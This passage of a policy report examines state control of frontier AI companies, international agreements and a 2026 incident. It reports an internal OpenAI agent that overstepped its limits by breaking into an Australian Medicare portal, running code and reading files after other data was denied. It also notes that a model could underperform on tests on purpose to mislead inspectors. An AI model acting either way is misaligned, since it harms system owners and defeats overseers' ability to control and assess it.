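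The companies could publish much better evidence without revealing how their models work. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the computing power used for each new model, the division of research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. A simpler substitute would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would suggest whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop. Anthropic has made a start by publishing three measurements of the pace of AI development alongside its figure of 26 per cent for the share of its AI R&D work that Claude "leads" (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

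Published figures would be least reliable when they mattered most. Forethought warns that a small group could instruct a model secretly loyal to it to do badly on tests, so that outsiders would underestimate the model. Inspectors would then need training records and computing logs as well as test results. A government without the right to demand them would have to get that right from a company that already had something to hide.

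## What forms of state control are proposed, and could they create a worse danger?

Proposals for state control of AI companies range from lighter measures, such as published safety plans and a right to demand training records, to public ownership and a permanent ban on the most advanced systems. A government with heavier powers could better guarantee that a company keeps its promises, but it could also do more harm if its leaders used the company's models against their opponents.

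Two tests help to compare the proposals. A measure passes the company test if it ends a company's uncontrolled power, so that someone outside can stop dangerous work even if the company's managers object. It passes the ruler test if it does not give uncontrolled power to whoever directs the state. In Pettit's terms, the company test concerns dominium and the ruler test imperium.

### Disclosure and private auditors

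The lightest measure is to make companies publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, as California does. Anthropic also supported New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which Amodei groups with California's law as transparency legislation in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Disclosure would at least produce evidence for better rules later. By June 2026 he thought disclosure alone was no longer enough, because Claude Mythos Preview had shown that a frontier model could threaten computer networks everywhere.

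Disclosure fails the company test because the company still makes every decision. A company can also write a report that satisfies the law but reveals little. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law and kept its own policy separately. He doubts that legislators could write reporting requirements that xAI or Meta would find hard to game.

A slightly stronger measure is for the government to approve private auditors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies and let each AI company choose whether to join one. The body would check that the company meets a heightened standard of care. In return, the company would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards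 and methods of checking, with safeguards against competing on leniency.

Ball prefers this to a single government regulator, which he thinks would adapt too slowly. He also wants the rules to apply to companies rather than particular models. A rule that covers every model above a certain size soon applies to smaller firms too, because models of that size become ordinary within a few years. Such rules can also miss new methods, as some did when developers began improving models through extra training after the main run. Supervising the whole company would cover models it uses only internally, which matters because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model.

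Ball's scheme is voluntary, however, so a reckless company could stay out and risk being sued. Lawsuits come after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough disaster. Amodei also rejects the scheme's central bargain. He says, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. A similar California bill, SB 813, would have had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, but it stalled in 2025.

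### Powers to stop a model

Amodei's June essay compares frontier models to aircraft, which American regulators must certify before they carry passengers. He proposes compulsory tests of models above a computing threshold for four risks: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Either a government agency or private organisations under government inspection could run the tests. The government could then block a release, but only over those four risks and with protection against political favouritism.

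On 30 November he went further. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the five principles he wants in a law for frontier companies:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Agencies or licensed testers examine the models, and regulators can block training, internal use or release.
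- Outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with access like an employee's.
- A much more capable model cannot help to develop the next frontier models for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
- Regulators stop models that pass certain capability thresholds if safety has not improved to match.

The wait would limit how often AI models can help build their successors. A 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year, a 60-day wait would allow six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying would allow 26. Training time would reduce these numbers, but each generation could still be a large advance on the last. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks the plan would let companies get "dangerously close" to AI that improves itself without people, according to Common Dreams (2026).

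The power to block is the most important addition. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking scholar and law dean at the University of Wyoming, objected to Amodei's earlier comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. She pointed out that bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force out its managers and, in extreme cases, close it. Evaluators without such powers looked to her much like an internal compliance department, according to comments she made to CNBC, reported in Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). The November plan addresses much of this objection, because a regulator could act on the evaluators' findings. It does not address Hill's other warning, that bank supervisors failed to prevent major collapses and often grew too close to the banks.

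A government with the power to block models also needs testers who can keep up with releases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require a federal agency to test each frontier model before release. The agency could not block a model, and the company could release it anyway if the agency missed a deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore check very little. The institute suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private testers.

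Amodei suggests that the same agency, part of the US Commerce Department, set capability thresholds. It began as the AI Safety Institute and, after two name changes, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In its briefing *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how changes in staff and leadership have affected the agency's capacity and independence.

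Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that any agency could do the job, because nobody can yet reliably predict how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would continue dangerous work with "a stamp of approval". The objection is serious, since a bad test that reassures people can be worse than no test. It applies less to the compulsory wait, which takes effect whatever the tests find.

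The European Commission already has some of these powers. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine is imposed, and can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

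The Commission can protect Europeans from a dangerous product, but it has little power over a model that an American laboratory uses only for its own research. It also cannot force a company to keep supplying anyone. If it ordered the withdrawal of an American model that a European ministry depends on, the ministry would lose the model and gain no protection.

### Shares, utilities, public ownership and a ban

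Governments could also hold golden shares in AI companies. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim reports proposals for shares that would let governments veto a company's decisions when public safety is threatened. A government can use a veto only if it learns of a decision in time, so it would also need the right to inspect the company's research. It also matters who in government holds the veto. The golden share in U.S. Steel gives its powers to Trump by name while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards.

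Kim's own model is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that supplies electricity in the American South. During the First World War the government began building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to make explosives. In 1921 Henry Ford offered to buy the factories and lease the dam, promising cheap fertiliser and a million jobs. Congress turned him down and later created the TVA to run the dam. Kim proposes that the public similarly control some of the computing power, electricity and data on which AI companies rely. It would also control models for especially sensitive work such as defence and code-breaking.

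A lighter form of state control would leave AI companies in private hands but regulate them as utilities, with published terms and a duty to serve customers. This would protect a ministry that depends on one supplier from being cut off at will. However, an American law would probably protect American customers first, and would help foreign ministries only if it explicitly covered them. A duty to serve would also not limit what a company builds for itself.

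Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of each large AI company. Trump administration officials have also held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about federal stakes or a share of profits, according to reports cited in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). How much control the government would gain depends on the voting rights. Nonvoting shares held by the public, another idea that Kim mentions, would spread the profits without changing who controls the companies. A majority of the votes would let the government choose the directors and, through them, stop a training run.

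The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Sanders compares slowing down to easing off the accelerator while driving towards a cliff. Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might get ahead, that the benefits of AI are large, and that companies can build it safely.

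Enforcing the permanent ban would require a definition of superintelligence that inspectors could apply before anyone had built it. Such a definition would be hard to write, because a model may already exceed nearly everyone at mathematics and still fail at ordinary office work. The temporary pause would be easier to enforce, because inspectors would only have to find large training runs, not judge each model. But it would delay useful models along with dangerous ones.

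| Measure | Does it end the company's uncontrolled power? | Does it give uncontrolled power to whoever directs the state? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | No | No |
| Approved private auditors | Only for companies that join | Unlikely while several auditors compete |
| Testing with power to block | Yes, if it covers internal models and the tests work | Possibly, because officials could threaten a company they dislike |
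| European Commission powers | Partly, for models on the European market | Unlikely, because the Commission has no army and courts review its decisions |
| Golden share | Partly, if its holder can also inspect | Yes, if one person holds the veto |
| Public utility | Mostly for customers, less for research | Depends on who appoints and dismisses its managers |
| Public ownership | Yes, with a majority of the votes | Yes, unless other bodies can stop the government |
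| Ban on superintelligence | Yes for the banned systems, if inspectors can find them | Unlikely if it covers the state's own laboratories |

### A ruler who needs fewer people

The ruler test matters more with AI than it did with steel or electricity. A ruler who wants to break the law needs people to carry out the orders, and some may refuse. In August 1991 hardline Soviet officials seized power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In 1972 the White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax service, a list of President Nixon's opponents to investigate. Walters put it in a safe and did nothing with it.

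The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that human staff are a significant check on the American executive, because soldiers and civil servants have values and interests that differ somewhat from the president's. AI systems could do much of their work, including collecting information and investigating possible offences. If the Nixon White House had given its 1972 list of political opponents to an automated tax service, the service might have begun investigating them at once.

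Suppose an unlawful operation needs 200 people, and each has a 2 per cent chance of refusing in a way that stops it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody stops it is 0.98 to the 200th power, or about 2 per cent. If AI systems do most of the work and only ten people are needed, that chance rises to 82 per cent. A ruler can also choose ten loyal people more easily than 200. Real people do not decide independently, since one refusal often encourages others, but this makes a small group an even weaker safeguard because it has fewer people who might refuse first.

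The need for tax revenue also restrains governments. Charles I ruled England without Parliament for eleven years, but he had to recall it in 1640 because he could not pay for a war with the Scots. A government that drew much of its income from AI companies would need less from taxpayers and could worry less about their anger. In the United States, Congress would still have to authorise the spending. In a country with a weaker legislature, AI profits might make the government less dependent on taxpayers, as oil revenue has in several autocracies.

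Relying on officials and soldiers to refuse unlawful orders also has drawbacks. Officials can obstruct the lawful policies of an elected government, and armies have overthrown elected governments. But AI systems trained to refuse unlawful orders could not replace this human check if the executive controlled the developer, because the executive could have the developer train them to comply.

A government can automate its army or tax service without owning an AI company, because it can buy the systems. Ownership or compulsion would take away the supplier's ability to refuse. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms had little practical effect because other suppliers were available. If the government had owned all the leading laboratories, none of them could have refused.

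Presidents can put pressure on a company even without formal powers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 during a scandal over his ties to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back, but it reinstated him within a week, after Trump and Vice President J. D. Vance pressed the directors to do so, as Lau and colleagues recount. A legal right to appoint the directors of an AI company could give a president far more influence than this informal pressure did.

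The public corporation that Kim admires, the TVA, has had a similar problem. The president nominates its directors and the Senate confirms them, but in 2025 Trump dismissed several, leaving the board without enough members to make major decisions. A public body's independence therefore depends on the rules for dismissing its leaders.

### Divided control and its cost

The republican answer is to require several bodies to agree before anyone can use the most dangerous powers. Congress could set the standards, and an agency could apply them to each model. Courts could review the agency's orders, while state governments enforced their own laws. If several companies remained in business, no official could control every leading model by taking over one firm.

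Two proposals would restrain the government's own use of AI. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that Congress approve major government deployments of AI, somewhat as the Senate approves the president's senior appointments. Amodei's June essay proposes that autonomous weapons, and the systems that coordinate them, be subject to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. He notes that a fully automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained people would be more likely to object to.

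The power to halt a model's training or release is less dangerous than the power to control the model. A president who can halt a release can hurt the company, but that doesn't let him use its model against anybody. He gains much more if he can order the company to retrain the model or hand it over. A government could therefore be allowed to stop a model quickly but have to go through a slower process to control one. For example, an agency might halt a training run at once, but the halt would lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it. An order to supply or change a model would need approval beforehand.

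Even a power only to block releases can become a tool of domination, because an official who holds it can hint that a company's next model will pass more easily if the company stops criticising the government. Written reasons, a short list of permitted grounds and a prompt hearing would make the threat less credible. None of these existed in a usable form when the government's letter took Fable 5 off the market.

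Dividing control slows decisions. In Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, the San Francisco judge suspended the measures before her within three weeks, but her full ruling took 171 days. If research moved four times as fast as it does today, those 171 days would bring almost two years of progress at today's pace. Quick temporary orders partly solve this, but a judge who must rule in two weeks may defer to the agency's experts, particularly if the evidence is secret. Requiring approval beforehand could also be dangerous in an emergency, such as a cyberattack that only one company's unreleased model could stop.

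Sharing power also makes it easier to avoid blame, as the Starshield dispute showed, so a system with more bodies would need a written record of who ordered what.

If a government merged the laboratories, it would be easier to slow the race than with several separate companies, but it would also be easier for a ruler to capture the technology and abuse it.

### What the opponents say

In an essay for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes. He thinks competition reveals which ideas work, whereas under state control officials would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to pursue. He also warns that government ownership of communication technologies has endangered free speech. He would address AI's risks through broad-based taxes and rules that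 apply to everyone.

The history of the East India Company supports Thierer's case against government ownership. A government that owned half of an AI company would profit from its growth, and might be as slow to restrain it as Parliament was to restrain the East India Company while Bengal's revenue was at stake. But taxes would not stop a dangerous training run, and general rules on harmful conduct usually apply only after the harm. Thierer's case is much stronger against the ownership proposals than against inspection.

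David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar complaint about Amodei's November essay, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He thinks the incumbents would get to write any rules for frontier laboratories and could then shut out everyone else.

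Because thresholds age, as Ball points out, legislators would have to keep raising the size limit to spare smaller firms. Hill accepts that constant supervision is expensive and can favour large firms. There is no obvious way to exempt a newcomer close to the frontier without also exempting a dangerous model.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also suspects Anthropic, but for the opposite reason. He says its lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft of October 2026 that would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. If he is right, the companies may be more likely to capture the law by weakening it than by making it too strict. Amodei has since said he will make his five principles a top priority, and Bullock has asked for a strong bill that Anthropic would have to support or oppose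 in public.

Le Pogam's better argument is that Amodei wants to control AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. That is a fair objection to any law that lets officials block AI, but it is less fair to Amodei's work as a whole, since his June essay calls for protection against favouritism and has a section on limiting the state. His safeguards are still much vaguer than his tests, and a bill would need to make them as detailed as the tests.

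### Legislation after the November 2026 elections

The Democrats' new majorities are at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, so if everyone voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto as a reason to write a light bill that Trump might sign.

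Some Republicans do want more control. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), another law firm's briefing, reports support in both parties for measures such as compulsory kill switches, which would ensure that a company can shut down its own systems. One exit poll found that 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But voters worried about electricity bills or jobs may not agree on what to do about frontier models.

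The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It covers risk reports, outside audits and incident reporting for developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The original text would have stopped states from adding their own obligations in those areas. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would preserve stricter state laws. Her new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps to build its successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

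Companies want a single national rulebook because 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow. At a debate on 1 December, Utah Republican legislator Doug Fiefia said states were acting because Congress had not. He objected to a federal proposal to override state rules for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

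State laws matter for the ruler test too, because a president cannot dismiss a governor or a state attorney general. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the administration's attempts to override them has been a statute. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on the suits from xAI and the Justice Department.

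The leading federal proposals that AP listed in early December would all restrain companies, through safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reports and transparency rules. None would limit what the executive branch does with the models it buys. WilmerHale expects the new congressional majorities to oversee the executive branch, including the military's use of AI, through hearings, document requests and subpoenas. A subpoena can reveal an abuse, but only after the system is in use.

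## How can a company be bound by an agreement between states?

An American law can restrain OpenAI or Google, but a foreign government cannot enforce it, and a later Congress can repeal it. An agreement between states would give the foreign government a claim of its own. But the states would be making promises about AI systems that companies own, so the agreement would need some way to bind those companies.

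### What a company can sign

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, and a 1986 convention adds agreements with international organisations. Neither convention covers agreements with companies. When a company signs a contract with a government, a country's national law normally governs it, often that of the government that signed.

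The International Court of Justice distinguished a state's contract with a foreign company from a treaty in 1952. Iran had nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company a year earlier, although a 1933 concession gave the company rights until 1993. Only states can bring cases to the Court, so Britain sued on the company's behalf. Iran had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only over disputes about treaties, and Britain argued that the concession was also a treaty between the two countries because the League of Nations had helped to settle it. The Court rejected this argument by nine votes to five, with the British judge, Arnold McNair, in the majority. It held that the concession was a contract between Iran and a foreign company, and that Britain was not a party to it.

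An arbitrator gave a company's contract more weight in 1977. Libya had nationalised the property of two American oil companies, one of them a subsidiary of Texaco. Their concessions barred Libya from changing the terms without their consent and let them take disputes to arbitration under general principles of law. The arbitrator, René-Jean Dupuy, ruled that these clauses placed the contracts under international law. The companies could use international law to defend their contractual rights, but they did not gain a state's other powers. Dupuy ordered Libya to honour the contracts, and Libya eventually settled with about $152 million of crude oil. In BP's similar case against Libya, a different arbitrator had allowed only damages, so Dupuy's award is weak evidence of what the law is.

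Both disputes were about what a state owed to a company. Investment treaties have since let many companies take foreign governments to arbitration, as Philip Morris did over Australia's plain cigarette packaging. Mutual restraint requires holding a company to its promises, and international law gives governments much less help with that. A party, in the sense used for the American states of 1787, must take on duties that others can enforce.

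In *Architecture Without an Architect*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) describes a similar mismatch in AI. States keep the power to coerce, while a few companies decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it. International AI rules are overwhelmingly non-binding and cover few countries. He cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only seven states had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while about a hundred had joined none.

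### Inspectors in private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states. It has to cover private industry because companies use some of the ingredients of chemical weapons for ordinary purposes. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ink but can also be turned into mustard gas in one step. Chemical companies did not sign the treaty, but each member state promised to make it a crime under its own law for its companies and citizens to do what the treaty forbids states to do.

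Companies tell their government how much of the listed chemicals they make or use, and the government reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors visit some of the plants. For chemicals such as thiodiglycol, inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice and may stay up to 96 hours. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another country at short notice. The host may cover sensitive equipment, but must try to show in some other way that it is obeying the treaty. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

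American chemical companies helped test the inspection procedures and urged the Senate to approve ratification, partly because the treaty restricts trade with countries that stay out. But the law Congress passed in 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has restrained companies better than governments. Syria joined in 2013, yet investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, which was a mild penalty for chemical attacks on people. An AI treaty modelled on the convention would have the same weakness if a government broke it in its own laboratory.

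Inspectors would also find AI harder to examine than chemicals. A sample can reveal traces of a nerve agent, but nobody can reliably tell from a model's file what the model can do or whether the company has another copy. Large training runs are easier to inspect because they need large data centres.

### A company that contracts with an international authority

Companies that want to explore for minerals on the seabed beyond national waters sign contracts directly with the International Seabed Authority. That seabed belongs to no country, and the Authority controls mining there under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A company must promptly report incidents that threaten serious environmental harm, and the Authority can fine it or suspend or end its rights. Either side can take disputes over the contract to a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which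 gives the company limited access to an international court.

The company also needs a state to sponsor it. Nauru, a Pacific island country with about 12,000 people, wanted to sponsor a mining company but feared a damages bill that it could never pay. At its prompting, the Authority asked the chamber what sponsors owe. The chamber answered in a 2011 advisory opinion:

- A sponsor must use due diligence, which means passing adequate laws and enforcing them. It does not have to guarantee that the company never does harm.
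- If the company causes damage, the sponsor is liable only if it failed in its own duty and that failure led to the damage.
- Rich and poor sponsors must meet the same basic standard. Otherwise companies would register in whichever country demanded least.

Under the second rule, a victim can go without compensation if the sponsor did its duty and the company goes bankrupt. The chamber suggested that the Authority set up a trust fund for such cases.

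The arrangement assumes that companies cannot mine without the Authority. In April 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, held contracts with the Authority, applied for permission to mine in international waters from the United States, which has never joined the Convention. An AI company that disliked its contract could similarly look for a state outside the agreement. This would be harder if members controlled the supply of advanced chips and refused to sell to companies that left.

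### Pledges that companies sign beside governments

Companies can also sign non-binding promises at events that governments organise, as sixteen did in Seoul in 2024. The newest example is the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III presented at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft among those that agreed to the ten principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with relations between Britain and the United States, drafted them after a meeting the king held in Scotland in September.

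One principle reported in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The wording does not specify how large each party's share is or who decides. The drafters did not intend the principles to shape future regulation.

A government can make a company's pledge firmer by making contracts or permission to operate depend on it. In 2010 private security companies signed a code of conduct after scandals in Iraq, and an association of governments, companies and campaign groups now monitors them. Switzerland requires security companies that work abroad from Swiss territory to sign the code. Similarly, a government could buy AI only from companies that accept a common code and its inspectors.

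### A limit written into the model

A developer might also build a limit into its AI system, so that the system refuses forbidden work even when its operator asks for it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider this as one way for the United States to reassure its rivals. They worry that a country such as China might attack first if AI seemed about to give the United States overwhelming power. To prevent this, the United States would need to convince other states that it would not use AI to threaten their survival.

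They give three reasons for addressing the US government rather than the companies that build the models. The government may buy the most dangerous capabilities, it may become more closely tied to the companies, and rivals may assume such ties even where none exist. For example, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated this as a sign of American state power.

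Any such promise is hard to believe because a penalty that would deter a government today may seem trivial once it has overwhelming power, and because a peaceful government may give way to an aggressive one. Spending money to demonstrate good intentions does not help much, since an aggressive government would spend the same amount to avoid being attacked before it was ready. The promise would have to impose a heavy penalty on aggression itself or make it impossible.

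One proposal is for developers to add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the model specification, the document that sets out how their AI should behave, and train the model to follow it. The government could add rules for its own use of AI, such as a public process for changing the specification and audits whenever someone removes a guarantee.

Training such a limit into a model is an easy way to signal intent and probably worth doing, but it has serious gaps as a guarantee, which Patell and Guest set out themselves. Users often get models to do things the developers forbade, and anyone who holds the model's file can undo the training with little effort. Models also help to build their successors, so each would have to refuse to work on a new one without the same limit. Even a model with a reliable limit might help to invent a technology that someone later turns into a weapon.

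Rivals would also need to verify that the models they know about have the limit and that no other powerful models exist. Checking for unknown models could require them to track a large share of the computing power in the United States.

A more speculative idea is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the promiser loses by breaking the promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States keep many of its AI chips in a country outside its control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Too few chips would not deter an aggressive government, and Congress would not agree to send enough. A very powerful state might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to do so at the same moment it attacked its rival.

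All of this would bind a company only indirectly. The company writes the specification and can change it unless a law or contract prevents that. It may also run internal models without the limits it puts on public ones, as OpenAI did in the case below.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent failed to get non-public data from a health research institute and then turned to a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It found a way to run its own instructions on the server, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign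 that it had reached patients' records.

OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The agency's staff found the message in a daily check of a public mailbox, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Chesterman wants rules that make every AI system's actions traceable to a person, company or state, but in this case the link was known only from OpenAI's own records.

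Kwon flew to Sydney for a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and apologised, while Sam Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). A committee in Sydney has no practical way to compel an executive in San Francisco, so both decisions were up to OpenAI. The company had a commercial reason to send someone, since it wants Australian customers and goodwill.

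It is much less clear that OpenAI had a legal duty to report. Australia's rules on reporting cyber incidents mostly apply to organisations whose own systems have been attacked, and the government is only now considering a duty for AI companies. OpenAI said it would welcome one. The government is also reviewing whether the intrusion broke Australian law. The main computer offences require intent, and OpenAI says its models took actions it did not intend. A prosecutor would have to show that the company itself was at fault, for example because its culture tolerated such conduct.

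The United States probably owed Australia very little over the Medicare breach. A state answers for a company's conduct if the company acted on its instructions or under its control, and nothing suggests that happened here. But a state can also be responsible for failing to prevent harm from its own territory. In the 1930s, fumes from a private smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged farms across the border. The two governments agreed to arbitrate, and the tribunal held Canada responsible and set limits on the smelter's emissions. The principle covered only serious damage, though, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the breach's impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

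The International Court of Justice also held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. The US government could hardly have known about the breach in June, when OpenAI itself did not know. Australia accepts that states have such responsibilities in cyberspace, but the United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to make this a general legal duty.

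*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a broader obligation to regulate AI. It relies on states' duty to protect the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious and irreversible harm. The seabed chamber gives this argument modest support, since it detected a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. That trend has not yet produced a rule, and the paper concedes that the principle's exact legal meaning is still disputed. The argument concerns human extinction, so it would apply much better to a model that might escape control than to a hacked statistics portal.

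An agreement modelled on the seabed regime would have changed the outcome more than any of these rules. OpenAI's own contract would have required it to give prompt notice, and the United States would have had to show that it had adequate laws and enforced them. Australia could have complained about a breach of either obligation.

### Where diplomacy stands

On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. Altman told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also spoke, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. The Council can invite anyone it thinks can help, but only its fifteen member states vote.

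Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that France wanted an international framework, China wanted stronger regulation and emergency mechanisms, and the United States opposed a global regulator and preferred to share best practices.

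The United States and China have gone further with each other. When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after the two met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) mentions Xi's call to keep AI under human control but reports no such agreement.

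Companies do not take part in this dialogue, although some of their executives dined with the two presidents in September. This could weaken the incident channel, because Washington can warn Beijing only about incidents it knows of. If the agent that entered the Medicare portal had entered a Chinese ministry's system instead, Washington could not have used the channel to warn Beijing for at least the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. A rule requiring companies to tell their government at once would be an obvious addition. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks what counts as an incident and who will be at each end of the channel. It also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for now.

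British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the compact's four safeguards: human control of AI, openness by developers about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how companies manage those risks, and public benefit. Two of these are duties for companies, but governments would make the agreement. Burnham has consulted Amodei and Demis Hassabis, so companies have influence over the text but cannot vote on it.

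It is unclear whether the compact would bind anyone. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico report, says that few people know what form it will take and quotes an official who describes the approach as almost a coalition of the willing. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. American support may be hard to get, because Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, The Times of Israel reported. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) says that Britain has put the international agreement ahead of an AI law of its own, so it is asking others to impose duties on companies that British law does not yet impose.

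### A design with two states and six companies

A stronger agreement could combine parts of these approaches. Suppose two states, A and B, each have three frontier companies. The states agree that a company must wait 60 days, the shorter of the waits Amodei proposes, before using a much more capable new model to develop its successor. The limit also covers government laboratories, because otherwise either state could move the work there.

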